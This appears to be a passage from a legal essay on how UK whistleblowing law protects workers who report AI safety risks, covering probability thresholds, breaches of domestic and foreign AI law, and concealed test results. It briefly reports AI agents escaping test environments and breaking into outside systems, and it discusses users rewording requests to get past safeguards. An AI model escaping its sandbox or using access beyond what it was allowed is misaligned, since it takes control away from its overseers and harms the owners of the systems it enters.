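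The company could also point to section 100 of the same Act, which protects employees from dismissal for raising circumstances that are "harmful or potentially harmful" to health or safety. If Parliament had wanted section 43B to cover potential harm, it could have used those words there too.

A man who may get drunk and drive tonight endangers nobody until he sets off. Similarly, a model endangers the public once people can use it or it can affect them. Before then, the worker needs to show that this will probably happen, so "likely" still excludes dangers that will probably never reach anybody.

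*Kraus* was also about breach of a legal obligation. To "endanger" someone means to put them at risk, whereas a risk of breaching an obligation is not itself a breach. In *Twist DX*, Linden thought the result under section 100 was unlikely to differ from the result under section 43B, though neither side had argued that the results would differ.

The exposure reading is therefore better, but it needs a lower limit, or the Act would cover everyday risks such as using a kettle. The test from the child care case would work well here. Under that test, a risk is real if nobody could sensibly ignore it, given how bad the harm would be. A tribunal would not have to use that test, and no leading case has settled which of the two readings is correct.

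### Working the numbers

Suppose a fault in a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, and 50 million people use it. The expected number of victims is 50, and if the cases are independent, the chance that there will be none is effectively zero. The victim can be "any individual", so it is enough that somebody will probably get hurt, even though each user has only a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A report of this fault therefore meets the likelihood requirement on both readings.

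If the company is still testing the chatbot on 100,000 people, the chance of at least one victim is about 10%, so the same report fails on the injury reading. It would start to pass at about 693,000 users, when the chance reaches 50%. It is hard to see why Parliament would have wanted protection to begin at that number.

The readings differ more when the danger is a single catastrophe. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100, twice the number of people the chatbot would harm. But there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, so a warning about it fails on the injury reading. It would probably fail even if "likely" has the meaning from *Boyle*, since few people would say that something with a 1% chance "could well happen". On the exposure reading, the warning passes if the company will probably release the model and the tribunal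 accepts that 1% is a real risk, as it should when 10,000 lives are at stake.

| Situation | Chance of at least one victim | Injury reading | Exposure reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault harms one user in a million, with 50 million users | Almost 100% | Pass | Pass |
| The same fault, with 100,000 users | About 10% | Fail | Probable pass |
| A model due for release has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people | 1% | Fail | Possible pass |
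| A model would almost certainly hurt someone, but the company has only a 20% chance of releasing it | About 20% | Fail | Fail |

The last two rows show a weakness of the exposure reading, because a warning about a 1% chance of harm may qualify when one about a 20% chance does not. This is partly because the less likely disaster would be much worse, and partly because paragraph (d) requires the exposure to be likely, while the company in the last row will probably decide against the release. Kraus was in a similar position when he gave his advice, since Syltone had not yet decided what to do.

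These examples assume that somebody knows the probabilities. In practice, a worker who relies on a small chance of disaster has to explain where that chance comes from. Dr Niall Armes, the scientist in *Twist DX*, believed that contamination could make a diagnostic device give false results. In one email he told a colleague that she now had "the black swan" firmly in her sights, by which he later said he meant a sudden product catastrophe. Linden held that this email did not contain enough facts to qualify, but he allowed Armes to rely on a longer one about the technology and its risks.

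An AI researcher who wrote only that a model carried "serious tail risk" would probably fare no better. If she put the chance of disaster at 1%, she should give her reasons.

### What a 6% failure rate shows

The safeguards failed in 12 of the evaluator's 200 tests, or 6%. The chance that somebody will get hurt could be much higher or lower than that, depending on how many people send such requests and what they do with the answers.

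Suppose users send 10,000 similar requests a month and the safeguards fail at the same rate. The model would then give about 600 dangerous answers a month, or 7,200 a year. If one in 10,000 of those answers leads to a serious injury, the chance of at least one injury in a year is about 51%, just enough to meet the test on the injury reading. If the figure is one in 100,000, the chance is about 7%. The evaluator is unlikely to know which figure is closer to the truth.

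The period matters as well. Section 43B sets no time limit, so her lawyer could raise the chance from 7% to just over 50% by counting ten years instead of one. On the injury reading, her claim could depend on a guess about criminals and an arbitrary choice of period.

She has a good case on the exposure reading. The release is a week away, so the public will probably have access to the model. She also has evidence that the risk is real. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting past the safeguards, a user who tries 12 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts may not be independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time, but a determined user can keep changing the wording.

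### Models already in use

Once a company has released a model with weak safeguards, a worker can say that its use means people's safety "is being" endangered, without relying on the word "likely". A bridge with a cracked support endangers the people who cross it today, even if it will probably stand for another year. The device in *Twist DX* was already on sale, and Armes argued that it was putting large numbers of people at risk. The appeal tribunal did not have to decide whether that danger was present or likely.

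*Fincham* counts against the injury reading, which a company could still use to argue that nobody "is being endangered" unless an injury is happening or probable. The woman in that case complained of stress and did not have to say that illness was probable. The injury reading is also an unnatural way to describe the bridge. Even on the exposure reading, the present risk has to be real, so a fault with a one-in-a-trillion chance of hurting anybody would not count.

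A model can endanger people before its public release. If the company's staff use it to control laboratory equipment, a tester who finds that it ignores safety limits can report a present danger to those staff. If it runs only on an isolated server and controls nothing, the danger is still in the future. If the company has already withdrawn a faulty model, a worker can report that people's safety "has been" endangered.

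The evaluator spoke before the release, so she has to rely on "likely". If she had waited a week, she could have reported a present danger, but the law should not encourage testers to wait until a dangerous product is on sale. On the exposure reading, she loses little by speaking early, because a planned release makes the exposure probable. She could repeat her warning after the release, but if the company had already decided to take her off the team because of the first warning, the second could not be the reason for that decision.

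### Probability in American AI laws

American lawmakers have not set a percentage, so courts would have to decide how probable a "substantial and specific" danger must be under Senator Grassley's 2025 bill. In *Chambers v Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about similar wording that covers federal employees, a US appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It said a danger should not count if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. A court applying this approach to an AI disclosure could weigh a small probability against a very large harm, but it might still find a 1% chance too speculative.

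California's frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, comes closer to the exposure reading. One of its whistleblowing provisions covers a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those involving a biological weapon.

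A 1% chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people could meet that definition, because the risk must be material but the deaths need not be probable. A chatbot that harms 50 of its 50 million users would not meet it, because the victims are hurt in separate incidents. In Britain, a disclosure about the chatbot would easily qualify, but whether one about the biological attack qualifies would depend on how a tribunal reads "likely to be endangered".

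## Breaches of law, at home and abroad

A worker usually has an easier case if she can point to a breach of law rather than only to a danger. She can use paragraph (a) of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B*, which covers crime, or paragraph (b), which covers a person's failure to comply with "any legal obligation to which he is subject".

If the breach has already happened, the worker does not have to predict anything, so the 50% threshold for "likely" does not apply. The breach does not have to put anyone's health at risk either, so the worker can also report misuse of personal data or false claims to customers.

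A whistleblower can rely on several paragraphs at once, and usually should. Mr Williams, the adviser in the Welsh Assembly, relied only on crime and lost because "manipulate" need not mean anything criminal. Crimes often require a guilty state of mind, which an outsider can rarely see. If a company wrongly tells a hospital that it has tested a product, that is fraud only if somebody was dishonest, but it may be a breach of contract even if the mistake was honest.

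AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make guilt harder to establish. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, agents have recently broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Software cannot commit an offence, and under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 a person is guilty only if they know the access is unauthorised. An engineer who reports that her company's agent broke into someone else's server may therefore not be reporting a crime. She has a much better case if her manager found out and let the agent carry on.

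Paragraph (a) covers a crime by anyone. An employee who finds that customers are using the company's image generator to make pictures of child abuse can report this, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

A tester could extend this argument using section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. If a model will give bomb-making instructions to anyone who words the request cleverly, and millions of people can use it, somebody will probably commit that offence with its help. The tester would not have to show that a bomb was likely to go off, because collecting the information is itself the crime. No leading case has tested this argument.

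### "Wrong" is not enough

A worker who relies on paragraph (b) must have a legal rather than a moral obligation in mind. The main authority is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova* (2016). Miss Korshunova was a sales executive at Eiger, a broker of financial instruments, and dealt with traders at client banks through Bloomberg Chat. Staff at the firm shared their passwords. In spring 2014 she noticed that the managing director, Mr Ashton, was using her account to talk to traders without telling them who he was, which one trader called deception.

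On 14 May she found him at her screen again. She told him "It is wrong for you to log in under my name" and that her clients did not like him pretending to be her. She also kept changing her password. In July he moved three of her client banks to junior brokers and then dismissed her for gross misconduct.

The employment tribunal decided she had made a protected disclosure. It found that she believed "there must be a legal obligation" to tell clients whom they were dealing with, and that she could reasonably think her colleagues were breaching "some Industry Guidance or rules". She had shown the tribunal a guide by the financial regulator that listed password sharing as poor practice. The firm's compliance advisers thought no law required Ashton to identify himself.

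Mrs Justice Slade allowed the firm's appeal. She said that people may think an action wrong because it is "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance", even if it breaches no legal obligation. The employment tribunal should have identified the source of the obligation Korshunova had in mind, and how Ashton had failed to comply with it, before deciding whether her belief was reasonable. Slade sent the case to a new tribunal.

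She drew the rule from *Blackbay Ventures Ltd v Gahir* (2014), in which Judge Serota said that, except in obvious cases, it should be possible to check the source of an obligation against something like a statute or regulation. Korshunova's barrister argued that this conflicted with the earlier appeal in *Bolton School v Evans*, where the teacher had not named any law. Slade disagreed, because a school that leaves sensitive information about its pupils open to intruders is plainly at risk of breaking the law, which made *Bolton* one of the obvious cases.

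Slade said that the identification need not be detailed or precise, and the worker does not have to name the law when she speaks. According to the law firm Travers Smith, Mr Ibrahim, the interpreter who complained of false rumours about him, succeeded on this point in his first appeal. He had never used the word "defamation", but the appeal tribunal accepted that this was essentially what he was complaining about.

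If a chatbot shows one patient's medical notes to another, the breach is as obvious as the one in the *Bolton School* case, but releasing a model with weak safeguards does not obviously breach any legal obligation. A tester who says only that the release goes against the AI Security Institute's advice or a voluntary commitment is in roughly the same position as Korshunova.

Guidance can still be useful evidence of what the law requires in practice, such as which precautions a careful company would take, but the worker must also have the law itself in mind.

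### Mistakes about the law

*Eiger* may seem to conflict with *Babula*, which protects workers who make reasonable mistakes about the law. A paper by barristers at 11KBW suggested that *Eiger* might require reassessing *Babula*'s impact, or at least show that tribunals were still struggling to apply it. Judge Serota's words add to the difficulty, because a worker who wrongly believes an obligation exists cannot look it up.

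The cases are consistent if they concern different questions. Under *Eiger*, the tribunal must find out what the worker thought the law was, though under *Babula* she may be wrong about it. Mr Babula had a specific offence in mind, even though it probably did not cover the facts. Nobody established which law Korshunova thought Ashton was breaking, so the tribunal had no particular belief to test. *Babula* is also a Court of Appeal decision, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal cannot overrule.

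Suppose a tester reads in the news that the government is taking powers to make AI companies test their models, and assumes they are already law. If she reports that her company has skipped the tests, she has a specific obligation in mind and an understandable reason for her mistake. Her belief would be harder to defend if the company's lawyers had emailed all staff the week before to say that the law had not yet changed.

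### UK laws that reach AI companies

Several older, more general laws can apply to the companies that make frontier models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the laws that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. The examples below are invented.

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Employers must, so far as is reasonably practicable, avoid exposing people they do not employ to risks to health or safety. | A company tries out a delivery robot on a busy pavement, knowing that it often fails to notice wheelchairs. |
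| Negligence, under the common law | People must take reasonable care not to injure those whom their carelessness could foreseeably harm. | A company supplies a hospital with a dosing program that sometimes confuses milligrams and micrograms. |
| General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Producers may supply consumers only with safe products. | A talking toy that runs on a language model tells children how to light matches. |
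| UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 | Organisations must keep personal data secure and report serious breaches to the regulator, normally within 72 hours. | A fault shows users one another's conversations about their health, and the company tells nobody. |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Services on which users share content or search the web must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. | A website lets users publish their own chatbots and never considers whether some will produce images of child abuse. |

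Some of these duties have uncertain limits. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 for social media and search engines, so in its original form it did not cover every chatbot. Product safety law was written for physical goods, and it is unclear how far it covers standalone software. The Law Commission is reviewing the related law on liability for defective products. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a cyber breach.

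One difficulty with negligence is that a victim can sue only after suffering damage, so a company might argue that it has breached no duty until somebody is hurt. If that is right, a worker who speaks before a release would have to show that an injury is likely, which is the same problem that the injury reading of paragraph (d) creates.

Courts are also reluctant to hold one person liable for harm that another inflicts deliberately. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect this. But Lord Goff thought a villager who stores a large quantity of fireworks in an unlocked shed just before Guy Fawkes Night could be liable if trespassers set them off. A company that releases an AI model knowing that its safeguards fail is closer to the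 villager than to the cinema owner.

These uncertainties matter less to a whistleblower than to a victim. Someone injured by a chatbot has to prove that product safety law or negligence applies. A worker who reports the fault needs only a reasonable belief that her information tends to show a breach, and where lawyers disagree about whether the law applies, a tribunal should hesitate to call either view unreasonable.

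### Section 3 and "lawful" dangers

Much conduct that people describe as dangerous but lawful could arguably be unlawful under section 3 of the 1974 Act. The section protects the public as well as visitors to the workplace, and it applies beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Breaching section 3 is a crime, so a worker who relies on it can use paragraph (a) as well as paragraph (b).

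The prosecution has to prove a risk, not an injury. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the museum argued that nobody had shown the public could have inhaled them, but the Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough. The House of Lords added in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the Act is not aimed at trivial or fanciful risks. Once the prosecution has proved a real risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. The employer can refuse a precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

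Suppose a company knows that its new model sometimes explains how to make a poisonous gas. Releasing models is part of its business, members of the public may be affected, and the risk to them is more than fanciful. Postponing the release for a month to repair the safeguards would cost money. But the company might struggle to prove that this cost was grossly disproportionate when lives were at risk, so on this analysis the release is a crime.

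The argument can still succeed if the user played a part in causing the harm. In 2021 a court fined an NHS trust in Essex £1.5 million under section 3 for failing to deal with fittings that suicidal patients could use to hang themselves. The trust had exposed the patients to that risk, even though their own acts caused their deaths.

The company could reply that section 3 covers how an employer runs its operations, not what customers later do with its products. Section 6 of the same Act deals separately with manufacturers and suppliers, and mostly with articles for use at work. The company would say that Parliament would hardly have written such a limited duty if section 3 already covered every dangerous product. This argument has some force, although duties under the Act often overlap.

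The company could also point out that there appears to be no reported prosecution under section 3 over an AI model's responses to the public. In its November report, the Commons committee called for a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which suggests its members did not think an adequate one existed. But the committee was not interpreting section 3, and a new duty could cover many harms unrelated to health or safety, including financial harm.

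An American parent company may decide on the release while its London subsidiary employs the testers. Under *Hibbins*, a worker can report somebody other than her employer, but she would have to explain how the 1974 Act applied to the parent's decision. It is also doubtful that section 3 protects people abroad.

A criminal court might accept some of these objections, but an employment tribunal could still find that a worker reasonably believed the release would break section 3, even if it doubted that she was right. It is therefore hasty to describe many releases that put lives at risk as "lawful but dangerous". The description remains accurate for research that exposes nobody to a present risk, such as training a more capable model on an isolated server.

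Section 3 also reduces the difficulty over the word "likely". An employer breaches the section by exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A tester who relies on paragraph (b) needs to believe that the public will probably face a real risk, and a planned release makes that probable. She gets the same result as under the exposure reading of paragraph (d), without having to persuade a tribunal to adopt that reading.

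In the evaluator's case, no UK law forbids the release, so a court would presumably hold that section 3 does not apply to it. Under *Babula* she could still rely on section 3, but only if she reasonably believed at the time that her company was about to break the law. If she thought only that the release was dangerous, she cannot use paragraph (b). A tester who thinks a release would be illegal should write that down, for example as "I think this breaks our legal duty not to put the public at risk."

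### No frontier AI statute yet

Parliament had passed no statute on frontier AI by early December 2026, and the government does not appear to have introduced a bill devoted to it. Lord Holmes, a backbench peer, introduced a bill to set up an AI regulator in 2023 and again in 2025, but neither version became law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

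A bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, has come closest. On the day of the speech, Narayan told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. Within days the government had tabled a new clause. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover the developer of a model used by an energy company, for instance, as a critical supplier. Smith accepts that AI carries real risks but objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers.

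The bill was not yet law at the end of November. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), it was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December. It would also require data centre operators and some digital service providers to notify regulators within 24 hours of learning of a serious cyber incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. If the bill became law, an engineer who knew that her company was hiding such an incident could rely on paragraph (b).

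She cannot rely on the bill before it becomes law, because paragraph (b) covers an obligation to which a person "is subject". It is less clear whether she could report today that her company will probably break a duty that starts next year. The present tense of "is subject" counts against her, but if Parliament has already passed the duty and fixed the date, she could argue that the company is "likely to fail" to comply with it.

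### Relying on foreign law

Under section 43B(2), it does not matter where the relevant failure takes place, or whether the law that applies to it is that of the UK or of "any other country or territory". A worker in London can therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a breach of French or Californian law, even if the same conduct would be legal in the UK.

This matters for frontier AI because the EU and California have both passed laws that regulate it directly. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has extra rules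 for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Law | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No company may use AI for certain banned purposes, such as reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by the first date have until 2 August 2027. |
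| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of recruitment tools and other high-risk systems must manage risks and allow for human oversight. | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days) and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. | 1 January 2026 |

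Suppose a tester in London finds out that her company is selling a very large model in France without ever having tested whether its safeguards can be bypassed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires that kind of testing, so she can point to a specific obligation, which should satisfy *Eiger*. She does not have to live in the EU or tell anyone there. If the company sold the model only in Britain, the Act would probably not apply, and she would be relying on a mistaken belief that it did, which a specialist might find hard to defend.

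California's SB 53 would help a worker whose company breaks its own rules, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, and an employee in London learns that the company has cancelled the tests. In Britain the promise may be only a voluntary commitment, but she can rely on the Californian duty even if it falls on the American parent and not on the British company that employs her.

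British tribunals do not know foreign law, so a worker who relies on Californian law may need expert evidence if her employer disputes what it says. She needs only a reasonable belief, so she may still be protected if she misreads the law. She should, however, check that the duty has taken effect, since the EU has already postponed its rules on high-risk systems once. A tester who reports in December 2026 that a recruitment tool lacks the human oversight required by the AI Act is a year too early, although she may be able to rely on British equality law if the tool also discriminates.

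The evaluator would need more than the 12 failures she found to rely on either law. Neither sets a maximum failure rate, and a company can assess a risk properly and still release a model that sometimes fails. If she also knew the company had ignored her results and made no attempt to reduce the risk, she could reasonably believe it was breaking Article 55, provided the model was large enough and was going on sale in the EU.

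### The DeepMind engineer's claim

The most prominent British case on these questions involves Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Foxglove, a campaign group for fairness in technology, announced that a research engineer from DeepMind's London office, who has not made his name public, was taking Google to an employment tribunal. Foxglove supports his case, and its account, *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, gives his side.

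Google provides cloud computing to Israel's Ministry of Defence. In February 2025 it also dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The engineer criticised Google for both, using internal forums, emails and flyers, and helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore the pledge. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, summarising a Guardian report, the flyers accused the company of supplying "military AI" to forces "committing genocide" and asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?"

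Human resources called him to meetings, which left him with the strong impression that Google did not want staff to criticise the policy change or link Google UK with the war in Gaza. He handed out more flyers and put up posters, and then lost his job.

Foxglove dates his dismissal to October 2025, but Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* and NDTV date it to September. According to NDTV, Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. If he did resign, he can normally claim unfair dismissal only if Google's conduct entitled him to resign.

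He has brought claims for unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment, and discrimination based on his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. For the whistleblowing claim, he argues that he was alerting colleagues and managers that Google was failing to comply with a legal obligation under international law to prevent genocide. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for expressing opinions or debating in line with company policy. No hearing or ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

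Under *Eiger*, the tribunal would first have to decide whether he had a legal obligation in mind when he wrote the flyers and emails. Asking whether a salary is "worth this" appeals to conscience, and the petition concerned Google's own principles, which are not law. A slogan may also contain too little information to qualify. But genocide is a crime, so accusing a company of helping with it is more specific than calling its conduct wrong. His emails and forum posts may be clearer than the flyers.

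He can cite Article I of the Genocide Convention of 1948, in which states undertake to prevent and punish genocide, as the source of the duty. That meets the requirement that somebody should be able to look the obligation up, and he gets further than Korshunova did.

It is much less clear that Google "is subject" to the duty. The Convention binds the states that have joined it, and British courts do not normally enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. Section 43B(2) may not help, because it refers to the law of a country or territory, and a treaty between states is not obviously that kind of law.

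The International Criminal Court Act 2001 might serve him better. It makes it an offence under English law to commit genocide or war crimes, or to help someone else commit them, so he could rely on paragraph (a). He would need a reasonable belief that his information tended to show such help, which would probably require some knowledge of what Google supplied and what the Israeli army did with it.

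If he is wrong about the Convention, he can still rely on *Babula*, because an engineer cannot be expected to know treaty law as a barrister would. He could also point to a July 2025 report by the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories. According to Computer Weekly, the report called on technology companies to stop their activities in Israel and the occupied territories immediately, and concluded that Google's parent, Alphabet, would have withdrawn long ago if it had carried out proper human rights checks. Google would answer that a call to withdraw does not prove a company has a legal duty to prevent genocide.

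## Broken safety promises and concealed test results

Some AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises about testing or safeguards that no statute requires, and many have published their own safety policies. Breaking such a promise is not on the list in section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, so a worker who reports it has to connect it to something that is, such as a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety.

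### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading AI companies made promises that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test the models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, the company published a model card, a document describing a model and the tests on it, 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. A longer version published on 28 April described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

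On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), came from the campaign group PauseAI UK. The parliamentarians asked Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

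A spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its commitments and its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the company told TIME that it had given the Institute this model only after releasing it. In April, a Google product head had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users.

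Google appears to have published a fuller report in late June 2025, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). That December it promised the Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), does not say that access must come before release. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs.

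MPs have been questioning whether voluntary promises are enough. Dame Chi Onwurah, a committee chair, asked the AI minister this in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had to attend an urgent hearing. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

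Suppose an employee in London had told her manager on the day of the release that Google was breaking the Seoul commitments. She would have disclosed information, and she could easily have believed that doing so was in the public interest. But she would have struggled to fit her disclosure into one of the categories of wrongdoing listed in the Act. No UK statute required the report, and a missing report does not in itself endanger anybody, particularly if the company has run the tests.

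She might have thought promises made at a government summit were legally binding. *Babula* protects reasonable mistakes about the law, so an engineer who believed this might still have had a claim, but someone who worked on the company's AI policy could hardly have made the same mistake.

### Promises in contracts

A safety promise becomes a legal obligation if it is a term of a contract. If a company's contract with a hospital says that it will test every update of a dosing program for dangerous errors, skipping one test breaches the contract. An employee who reports this can rely on paragraph (b), which covers legal obligations, even if the hospital has not complained or lost any money.

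Depending on the contract's wording, a company that promised only "reasonable efforts" to test its updates may be able to miss a test without breaching the contract. A pledge to the general public is not usually a contract, because nobody has given anything in return and the company probably did not intend to be legally bound.

An agreement with the government may not be a contract either. The memorandum with Google DeepMind, which runs for 36 months, and the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* both describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding". If either company refused to let the AI Security Institute test its next model, an employee could report a broken promise but not a breach of contract. To report a breach of contract, she would need to find the same promise in a binding agreement, such as a contract to supply a government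 department.

The commitments that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others made to the White House in September 2026 have the same weakness, because a promise that binds a company only morally is not a legal obligation under *Eiger*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, presumably under contract. If such a contract requires the company to hand over its test results, an employee who knows that her manager has withheld some can report a breach of it.

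### Promises to consumers

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, breaking a voluntary code of conduct can be an unfair commercial practice, which the Act prohibits. Four conditions must hold:

- The promise is part of a code of conduct, meaning an agreement or set of rules for traders who choose to accept it.
- The company says that it complies with the code.
- The requirement leaves the company no discretion, and it is possible to verify whether the company has complied.
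- The breach is likely to make the average consumer take a different decision about a product, such as whether to buy it.

*Unfair commercial practices*, guidance from the UK's consumer protection regulator, the CMA, gives the example of a trader who advertises with the logo of a sustainable wood scheme. The scheme forbids hardwood from unsustainable sources, but the trader's product contains wood from endangered rainforests. If buyers care about this, the trader has broken the law as well as the scheme's rules.

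The Seoul commitments fit less well. They are arguably a code of conduct, and Google said it was fulfilling them. But the promise to involve independent evaluators applies only "as appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion. The promise to disclose who took part is firmer, although without a deadline it is hard to tell when a company has broken it. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because few people choosing a chatbot have heard of model cards. The Act also came into force 12 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so older regulations governed the release itself.

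A company's own safety policy is even less likely to count as a code, because the definition refers to rules for "traders" and the policy covers only one trader.

A false statement about safety is easier to use because it does not have to involve a code. The CMA's list of information that can affect a consumer's decision includes a product's risks, the results of tests on it and the extent of the trader's commitments. Suppose a subscription page says, "Outside experts test every model before we release it", and an employee knows that nobody outside the company has tested the latest one. If the claim is likely to influence customers, the company is breaking the law.

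The company may also be committing a crime. Misleading consumers with false information is an offence under the 2024 Act, although companies that took proper care have a defence. Breaking a code of conduct is not an offence. The employee could therefore rely on paragraph (a) of section 43B, which covers crime, as well as paragraph (b). Neither route under the 2024 Act would help her if the company sold only to businesses, because these rules protect individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their business.

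### Promises to investors and foreign law

It can also be unlawful to tell investors falsely that a company follows its safety policy. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to make a materially false or misleading statement, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is, in order to persuade somebody to invest. For example, an employee might know that a director told investors the company had completed its tests for biological weapons risks when he had just cancelled them.

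This law is about deception, so it does not oblige the company to keep its promise. If the director honestly said in March that the company would run the tests, changing his mind in June does not make that statement false. The employee would also need some reason to think investors cared about the tests. They might well care if a failed test would delay the company's most profitable product.

California's SB 53, which a worker in London can rely on, comes closest to making a large developer's own safety policy legally binding. But the duty covers only what the company's published framework says about catastrophic risk. The company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so an employee should check which version applied on the day. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California is still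 working out how to implement the law, and its choices will matter well beyond the state.

### Deliberate concealment

Paragraph (f) of section 43B covers the deliberate concealment of information that tends to show any of the other matters on the list. A worker who relies on it needs a reasonable belief that the information tends to show one of those matters and that somebody is deliberately hiding it.

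Paragraph (f) therefore covers concealment only when the hidden information tends to show a matter in one of the other categories. A manager who hides results showing that a model is bad at French may be deceiving his colleagues, but those results do not tend to show a crime, a danger or anything else on the list.

A tester who has test results that show a danger can usually disclose them under paragraph (d), the danger category, without needing paragraph (f), the concealment category. Paragraph (f) is more useful to people who know about the concealment but have not seen all the hidden material. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to delete a folder called "nerve agent failures" the day before an outside auditor arrives. The engineer has not opened the folder, but its name and the timing of the order give him grounds to believe that it contains evidence of a danger.

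No leading case appears to explain what "deliberately concealed" means. Carelessness is clearly not enough. Silence may not be enough either, since companies keep most of their test results private for ordinary commercial reasons. Google's delay in 2025 would be a weak example of concealment, because the company said it would publish its safety tests later and the results it eventually published did not show a dangerous capability.

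### Results left out of a report

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can guide novices through making a nerve agent, and the model succeeds in 9 of 50 trials. A manager tells the employee writing the public model report to leave out this result, and the report says that testers found no serious risks.

The employee has a good case under paragraph (f). The nine results tend to show that the model would endanger people if the public could use it, and the manager's instruction shows that the omission was deliberate. The reassuring sentence makes it hard for the company to argue that it simply chose not to publish everything.

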